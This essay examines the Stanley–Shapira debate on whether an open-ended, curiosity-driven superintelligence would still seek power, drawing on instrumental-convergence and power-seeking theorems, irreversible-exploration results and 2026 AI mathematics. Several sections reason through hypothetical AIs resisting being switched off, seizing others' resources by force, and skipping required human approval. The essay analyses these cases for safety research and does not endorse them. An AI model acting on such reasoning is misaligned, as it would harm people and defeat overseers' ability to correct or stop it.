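Arguments about exploitation try to show why an agent should have coherent preferences. A robot might spend one unit of energy moving from room A to room B, another moving from B to C, and a third returning to A. If it cares only about which room it is in, its preferences are circular and it has wasted three units. But if it values each change of room at two units, it has a net gain of three. Its movements are the same in both cases, so an observer can call it incoherent only after deciding what it cares about.

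Without some limit on what an agent might care about, almost any behaviour maximizes something. For any agent, one can define a utility function that gives 1 to every complete history in which the agent does exactly what it would do in each situation, and 0 to all others. The agent maximizes this function, and a similar function can be defined for a stone.

An AI's wandering doesn't prove that it isn't a maximizer, because some utility function rewards exactly that wandering. But the existence of such a function is no reason to fear that the AI will force the world into a particular state. That fear is justified only if the AI has stable preferences about how the world turns out, and coherence theorems don't prove that advanced AI will have them.

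### Building a computer in 1844

Stanley and Shapira also disagreed about whether a clever enough planner could get past missing stepping stones. They imagined going back to 1844, about a century before the vacuum-tube computer ENIAC, and trying to build a computer. Stanley said the attempt would fail because someone intent on computers would have ignored vacuum tubes. Shapira said this only shows the limits of human intelligence, and that a superintelligence could have skipped vacuum tubes and gone straight to a modern electronic computer.

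Stanley replied that nobody can foresee the "tech tree", the order in which technologies make one another possible. An AI would have better hypotheses than people do, but would still have to test them and make discoveries one after another. In *The Trap of the Objective (Ep. 288)*, a 2025 conversation with the podcast host Jim O'Shaughnessy, he explains that he trusts interest more than distant goals because people draw on everything they have experienced when they judge something interesting, but know very little about the circumstances in which someone will reach a distant goal.

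The example suits Stanley less well than it seems to, because a computer doesn't need vacuum tubes. In 1941 the German engineer Konrad Zuse completed a programmable computer made of relays, which are switches worked by electromagnets. A planner in 1844 would have found some of the requirements already met:

| Requirement | When people had it | How a planner in 1844 could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Design for a programmable machine | 1830s (Charles Babbage) | Reading |
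| Electrical switch | 1830s (the relay) | Copying |
| Method for doing logic with switches | 1930s (Claude Shannon and others) | Reasoning |
| Vacuum tube that amplifies a signal | 1906 (Lee de Forest) | Experiment |

Shapira has a good case with the relay computer, because its main parts existed about a century before anyone put them together, and a much better reasoner might have seen what they could be used for. The vacuum tube supports Stanley's view. Physicists identified the electron only in 1897, and it is hard to see how anyone in 1844 could have worked out by thought alone what a hot wire does in a vacuum.

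But a planner wouldn't have to foresee the tube. If it found relays too slow, it could look for a faster switch by testing how electricity behaves in every material and gas it could obtain, and keep whatever looked promising. Much of this work would lead nowhere, but the planner would still be doing it in order to build a computer. Stanley's argument works against a planner that pursues only what resembles the goal, but much less well against one that sets aside effort to find out what it doesn't know. He could reply that the survey would be hopelessly large, since vacuum tubes also depended on better pumps and glasswork. That is a serious problem for Shapira's claim that a superintelligence could succeed on the first try, though it doesn't show that the project would fail.

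Stanley describes the stepping stones as hidden in fog, but thinking can reveal some of them. He told O'Shaughnessy how he once bred variations of an alien's face on Picbreeder. The eyes slid down until they looked like wheels, and he steered the picture towards a car. Someone looking for a car would not have picked the face. But everything connecting the face to the car was inside the computer, so a searcher able to calculate enough of the face's possible descendants could have foreseen the car. In 1844, by contrast, nobody knew the facts about hot wires, and no amount of calculation would have supplied them.

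### The room above human optimization power

Stanley agreed that some form of intelligence could dominate people as people dominate monkeys, but he told Shapira that an AI would not dominate people in optimization power. Asked whether humans are already near the peak of that power, he answered, "We might be, but I don't know." He argued that a superintelligence would see that setting distant goals is futile, because the path to them can't be foreseen, and would explore instead.

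Better prediction has severe limits in some systems. If small errors in a forecast double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, because doubling ten times multiplies an error by 1,024. If technology behaves like that, a superintelligence might not see much further ahead than people do.

An agent can reach more goals without seeing further ahead, though, if it is more reliable or faster. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the plan 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time. Or suppose a project depends on ten unforeseeable discoveries, made one after another. If each discovery takes people five years and an AI six months, people finish the project in fifty years and the AI finishes it in five.

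Stanley expects a superintelligence to be exceptionally good at finding stepping stones. Each one may turn an ambitious objective into a modest one, and he accepts that aiming works for modest objectives. On his own view, then, an AI that explored much better than people would soon be able to achieve many goals that they can't.

Stanley also conceded that humans optimize better than chimpanzees, though he didn't think this was what mattered about humans. Neither species can foresee which steps will lead to a distant goal, so the human advantage must have come from something else, and he gave no convincing reason why that advantage should stop growing at the human level.

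Someone can hold much of Stanley's view and still accept that optimization power will grow. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who also regards advanced AI as open-ended, told Shapira that achieving goals would probably seem a silly notion to a superintelligence. But he finds the idea that humans are near the ceiling of intelligence as absurd as the idea that physics allows no faster runner than the cheetah. When Shapira asked whether AI's measured optimization power would still rise exponentially, Goertzel said "Sure". He compared that power to his ability to beat his five-year-old daughter at playground games, which he doesn't care much about. Stanley's premises support this position better than his own, because they concern what a superintelligence would want to spend its time on and don't put a low limit on what it could do.

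### The mathematical results of 2026

AI has already surpassed people at reaching set targets in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

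The month before, OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt.

These problems were objectives in Stanley's sense, and mathematicians had thought many of them very hard. He could answer that the stepping stones were already in place and the objectives had become modest without anyone noticing. Some evidence fits this. Scientific American describes an AI proof that had always been within human reach, and quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who suspects that a reputation for difficulty keeps people from trying. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website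 of problems posed by Paul Erdős, had wondered whether techniques unknown to Erdős could resolve many of the obscure ones. One of OpenAI's most important papers, a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

But the model also produced stepping stones of its own. One paper is about whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the proof depends on two other new results from the same release. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten proofs, so outsiders usually can't tell whether the model proved one result in order to prove another. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says the papers contain clever new ideas that mathematicians could build on once they understood them.

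A complete proof has to establish every step or rely on results already proved, so the model didn't skip any stepping stones. It found the steps it needed while aiming at a stated problem, which should be unlikely for ambitious objectives if Stanley's argument is right. He can point out that OpenAI reported progress on fewer than one in ten of the problems it tried. Some of the others may depend on ideas nobody has had yet.

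People had also supplied the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that AI is using up good open problems faster than the field can replace them. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, imagines progress stalling even though AI has become superhuman at mathematics, but stresses that this is not a prediction. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, wants mathematicians to keep deciding for themselves which mathematics is worth doing. This supports Stanley's view that solving problems is only part of intelligence. It also suggests that AI can be far better than humans at optimizing in a field while people still choose most of the questions.

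Mathematics is an especially favourable case for Shapira because it needs no physical experiments. The axioms already determine what follows from them, so the uncertainty comes from reasoning that nobody has done yet, and a program can check the result.

A field that depends on experiments would be a closer test. Suppose an AI could reach the same findings as the best human researchers with half as many experiments. That would fit Stanley's prediction that an AI would have better hypotheses but would still need to test them. It would also be a form of the growth in optimization power that he doubted, because a researcher who needs fewer experiments can reach more goals with the same resources. But each experiment would still take as long as it does for human researchers if it required waiting for a crystal to grow or a patient to recover.

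## Whether an AI driven by interests would still seek power

An AI that can achieve more than people can is most dangerous if it has a reason to take what people need. According to the theory of instrumental convergence, it would have one, because an agent will usually get more of whatever it wants if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. About an hour and forty minutes into their debate, Shapira asked Stanley whether he expected instrumental convergence in a superintelligence. "I think my answer here is no," Stanley said. He thought people were too quick to assume that such an AI would converge on goal-oriented behaviour.

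Stanley's objection is about an AI's ends, so it doesn't directly address instrumental convergence, which is about means. An AI could have no final goal, as Stanley expects, and still need electricity, laboratories and time.

### Interests, goals and the trip to Pluto

Stanley's better argument concerns a superintelligence that finds the idea of going to Pluto interesting. Shapira suggested that it might enslave humanity to get there. Stanley replied that it would have many other interests, and that an extreme step for the sake of Pluto would harm those too much. A maximizer whose only goal is to reach Pluto lacks this reason for restraint, because it loses nothing it values by sacrificing everything else.

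As an invented example, suppose an AI has ten interests and 100 units of resources to spend on them. The value it gets from each interest is the square root of the units it spends on it, so each extra unit adds less than the last. It could also take other people's resources by force, which would leave it with 200 units after subtracting what it used to take them.

| What the AI does | Budget | Interests it pursues | Total value |
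|---|---|---|---|
| Divides its budget evenly | 100 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Spends everything on Pluto | 100 | 1 | 10.0 |
| Takes resources, then divides them | 200 | 10 | 44.7 |
| Takes resources but ruins one interest | 200 | 9 | 42.4 |
| Takes resources but ruins five interests | 200 | 5 | 31.6 |

Stanley is right that an AI with ten interests would lose two thirds of the value by spending its whole budget on Pluto. But taking more resources helps all ten interests and raises the total value by 41%. An AI that cared only about Pluto would gain the same 41%, going from 10 to 14.1. Having many interests therefore doesn't reduce an AI's incentive to take resources unless doing so would ruin about half of those interests.

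The AI might fail, or people might fight back, but those risks would deter a single-minded AI too. Stanley would do better to question the square root. If the AI's interests took few resources to pursue, as pure mathematics does, doubling its resources would add almost nothing. But curiosity about the physical world tends to require a lot of resources. Later in the debate, Stanley himself imagined a superintelligence that wanted half of all available resources for an enormous particle accelerator.

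The same reasoning applies to the off switch. An AI can't explore anything while it is switched off, so each of its interests gives it a reason not to let that happen. Stanley's argument from opportunity cost then counts against his own position, because being switched off has a larger opportunity cost than anything else the AI could do.

Evolution, Stanley's favourite example of open-endedness, has no goal, yet it has produced organisms that guard their lives and compete for food. Stanley calls survival a constraint rather than an objective, but the constraint was enough to produce this behaviour. If companies keep and copy some AIs and discard others, a similar constraint could favour AIs that are good at staying in use, whatever they find interesting.

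### Curious agents in theory

Researchers have defined agents that seek only knowledge. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes two kinds introduced by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. Both start with a set of theories about the world and a probability for each. The entropy-seeking agent looks for observations it finds hard to predict, while the information-seeking agent looks for observations that will change those probabilities.

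Suppose an agent thinks two theories equally likely. It can run an experiment that will settle which is true, or watch someone toss a fair coin. Either result would carry one bit of surprise, but only the experiment would give the agent one bit of information about which theory is right. The information-seeking agent runs the experiment, while the entropy-seeking agent has no preference. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent.

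An information-seeking agent is a maximizer even though it isn't trying to reach a specific end state. It chooses the actions from which it expects to learn the most before a fixed end date. If someone switches it off early, it can't make any more observations, so it has a reason to prevent this as long as it still expects to learn something. It also has a reason to want better instruments.

Stanley's explorer would not meet this definition, because it would ignore information that is new but dull, such as the number of grains of sand on a beach. The information-seeking agent may also run out of things to learn, whereas an open-ended process is supposed to keep going. But these differences don't remove the incentive, because an agent that wants interesting discoveries can't make any while it is off either.

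*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) comes closer to Stanley's case because it doesn't assume that an agent maximizes anything. Its simplest example is a version of the video game Pac-Man with three possible endings. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but if he goes right he can end up with either a cherry or an apple.

There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings, and death has the highest value in only two of them. For each order that favours death, swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's gives an order that favours staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing its settings like this can redirect its choices. They prove that if every setting that leads to one group of outcomes has n distinct variants that lead to another group, then at least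 n times as many settings favour the second group.

This holds even if the agent doesn't choose well. It holds for an agent that picks an ending at random, and for one that chooses death if a die shows 1 and survival otherwise. It doesn't hold for an agent that always chooses death, because no setting changes that choice.

Whether the argument for power-seeking applies to Stanley's explorer depends on where its interests come from. If different training could have made it curious about almost anything, the argument applies, because most of those interests will be easier to pursue if it survives and has ample resources. But if every workable way of building a superintelligence produced much the same interests, we could infer little about it from the fact that most possible interests favor survival and resources. Stanley thinks people broadly share a sense of what is interesting, but he has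 not shown that an AI would have to share it.

Turner and Tadepalli treat power as being in a position to reach many different outcomes. Stepping stones bring further discoveries within reach, so an agent that explores in order to collect them is seeking power in roughly this sense.

This kind of power can be harmless. Someone who learns chemistry gains options without taking any from the neighbours. Going from Pac-Man avoiding a ghost to an AI overpowering humanity requires further assumptions about what the AI can do and whether cooperation would serve it better. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts power-seeking only to the extent that trained systems optimize the reward used to train them, and Turner and Tadepalli warn that training doesn't guarantee this. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) reviews the leading defences of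 instrumental convergence and argues that none establishes a version strong enough to support the fear that AI will take power from humanity.

Stanley's "no" is defensible if he means that nobody has proved a curious superintelligence would take over. But the gaps Thorstad finds also affect the argument about goal-maximizers, so they are no reason to think that an AI with interests would be less inclined to seek power than an AI with a goal.

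### Experiments that nobody can undo

Exploration can be dangerous even if an agent doesn't want power. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible from their current situation, in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything to be sure it isn't missing something better. Cohen and colleagues prove that any given event will then either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or so limited that it couldn't destroy itself if it tried.

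The theorem assumes that the agent never finds a way to get nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent that did could stop exploring. It also assumes that the agent explores extremely thoroughly, which Stanley's explorer doesn't do. He said on *SDS 611*, a 2022 episode of the SuperDataScience podcast, that only a completely random system is free of constraints, and that most of what it produces is garbage. An agent that follows its interests leaves most things untried, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

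But a milder version of the problem remains. If each of 300 experiments carries an independent 1% chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 95%. An explorer can reduce this risk by predicting which experiments are dangerous. But if Stanley is right that even a superintelligence could not foresee where its discoveries would lead, it would learn about some disasters only by causing them. Shapira's AI has much greater foresight, so it would have fewer accidents, but it would also be better at harming people on purpose.

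Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which defers to a mentor, such as a person, to explore, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Over time it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it hands over control falls towards zero. Because the mentor does the exploring, the agent is limited to risks that the mentor is willing to take. This design suits an AI that is learning a job people already do, but an open-ended AI is supposed to explore what no mentor has explored.

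### Whether people would be interesting enough to keep

A curious AI might spare people because it finds them interesting. Civilization is one of the two great open-ended processes that Stanley recognizes, and an AI that valued stepping stones would have a reason to protect a species that produces so many of them. It might even want people to be free, since captives would probably invent less.

Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that the AI would destroy people by taking their resources, and that it always divided its budget in the best way among its remaining interests. It would leave those resources alone only if it found people more than three times as interesting as each of its nine other subjects. Its interest in people might also fade as it learned to predict them. And a researcher's fascination does not guarantee good treatment, since biologists find mice very interesting and keep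 them in cages.

Shapira argued about a related hope in his 2026 *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*. Lumpenspace, a writer who wants faster AI development, rejects the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Critics of AI often illustrate the thesis with a superintelligence that turns the universe into paperclips. Lumpenspace said this would never happen because anything clever enough to do it would find it boring.

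Shapira asked when a program that was good at planning and told to make paperclips would get tired of them, if he had not programmed boredom into it. Lumpenspace answered that nobody could build such a program. He said that animals' goals become more varied and more open to revision as intelligence increases, and that improving an agent's intelligence changes what it wants. He also argued that an AI devoted to paperclips or to copying itself would lose out to one that wanted more intelligence.

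Shapira replied that an AI could pursue intelligence as a means, win the competition, and then make its paperclips. This seems right, because a paperclip-maker that would lose to cleverer rivals has a reason to become cleverer, but it leaves open whether the paperclip goal would survive the self-improvement. Much of Lumpenspace's evidence comes from animals, which got their curiosity from natural selection. Lumpenspace also said that the goals of current AIs become more varied as they become more intelligent, but he gave no examples. Developers who can train such variety into an AI may also be able to train it out.

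Even if Lumpenspace is right, people have little reason for relief. He expects superintelligences to want ever more intelligence, which is a standard example of a convergent means. He also thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that no biological humans will be left, and he doesn't mind because he expects what replaces them to be more valuable. Shapira compared people to mice whose territory shrinks when humans move in. The mice can't tell why the humans want the land, and they lose it however interesting the reason is.

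### Stanley's own view of the danger

Others have found open-endedness reassuring. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) contrasted the reward-maximizers that worried the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's "open-ended intelligence", which organizes itself and keeps developing beyond its earlier form. He concluded that writers on AI risk had mistaken the problems of one design for problems with AI in general, and that the dangers seemed smaller from the open-ended point of view.

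Stanley does not draw this conclusion. He told Shapira that "open-endedness is a different kind of danger," and he wants people to grapple with it. He said the probability of catastrophe is above zero but wouldn't put a number on it. His sense of it changes from day to day, and he finds good arguments on both sides. He was also torn about slowing AI development, because AI might relieve enormous suffering or might end in human extinction, and he found it unacceptable either to give up that relief or to risk extinction.

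Stanley told SuperDataScience in 2022 that controlling an open-ended system is close to a paradox, because open-endedness is about not imposing control. He proposed using constraints, which rule some things out without specifying a result. In a later interview for Lux Capital's *The future of science in an age of spending cuts*, his example was an AI laboratory that forbids finger painting but doesn't tell its researchers what to discover.

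Some constraints help creativity. Every organism has to be able to copy itself, which Stanley likens to walking around with a photocopier in one's belly. If a god instead gave offspring to anything above a certain weight, he suggests, evolution would produce big inert blobs. But he expects each tightening of safety constraints to reduce creativity somewhat, and at the extreme the system stagnates. He didn't say where the balance between safety and creativity should lie.

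He also did not think that avoiding open-ended algorithms would solve the problem. Once people and intelligent machines are building on each other's ideas, the system they form is open-ended, whatever algorithm the machines run. He therefore wanted researchers to study control in small, enclosed experiments first.

Stanley's collaborator Lehman had already asked, with Ecoffet and Clune in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), whether anyone can predictably direct the creativity of an open-ended search without stifling it. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues argue in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) that AI systems which keep generating new things on their own are especially hard to predict, control and keep aligned with what people want, and that researchers have neglected these risks. Both papers support Stanley's complaint that open-endedness deserves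 more attention from safety researchers, but neither depends on his claim that a superintelligence would not also be an optimizer.

When Shapira pressed him for a policy, Stanley tentatively suggested looking at the institutions that people have used to keep open-ended processes such as science and commerce in check. He also suggested requiring human approval for large decisions, probably forever. In his example, an AI that wanted half of the world's resources for a particle accelerator would have to ask first.

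Approval of this kind would help against an AI that wanted too much, so it is a sensible response to power-seeking, which Stanley says he doesn't expect. It would do less about dangerous discoveries. The people giving approval could easily see a project's size in advance, but on Stanley's own theory they would struggle to foresee its consequences. A cheap experiment with a virus could do more harm than an accelerator. The rule would also need a way to stop an AI that didn't ask for approval, and an AI with a strong interest in the accelerator might have a reason not to ask.

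### Leaving AI research and returning to it

Stanley told Shapira that worry about the risks was a big part of why he had stopped working on machine learning. He was unsure whether he could be proud of his work, and he wanted to step back and work out what he believed. In 2022, soon after leaving OpenAI, he had given SuperDataScience the more cheerful reason that he was starting a company to help people make lucky discoveries. But he also called progress in AI "gravely concerning" and said he wanted to work on something that put people at the centre instead of replacing them. The company became Maven, a social network built around chance encounters.

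In 2025, the year Doom Debates released the debate, Stanley went back, joining Lila Sciences, a company that aims to build "scientific superintelligence" and to have AI run experiments in automated laboratories. He now leads its open-endedness team of nine, which includes Lehman. According to Lila Sciences' *What’s a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), the chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, persuaded him by saying that he could assemble a team for fundamental research, with the money and time that major advances need, and that the team would work alongside scientists and robots in physical laboratories.

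Those are reasons to find the job attractive, but they don't answer the worry he had described to Shapira. The work does give him a chance to try out his suggestion about human approval. Lila Sciences expects people to keep setting priorities and allocating resources as its laboratories become more autonomous, and David D'Ambrosio, a scientist on Stanley's team, says people will also be needed for "sanity-checking".
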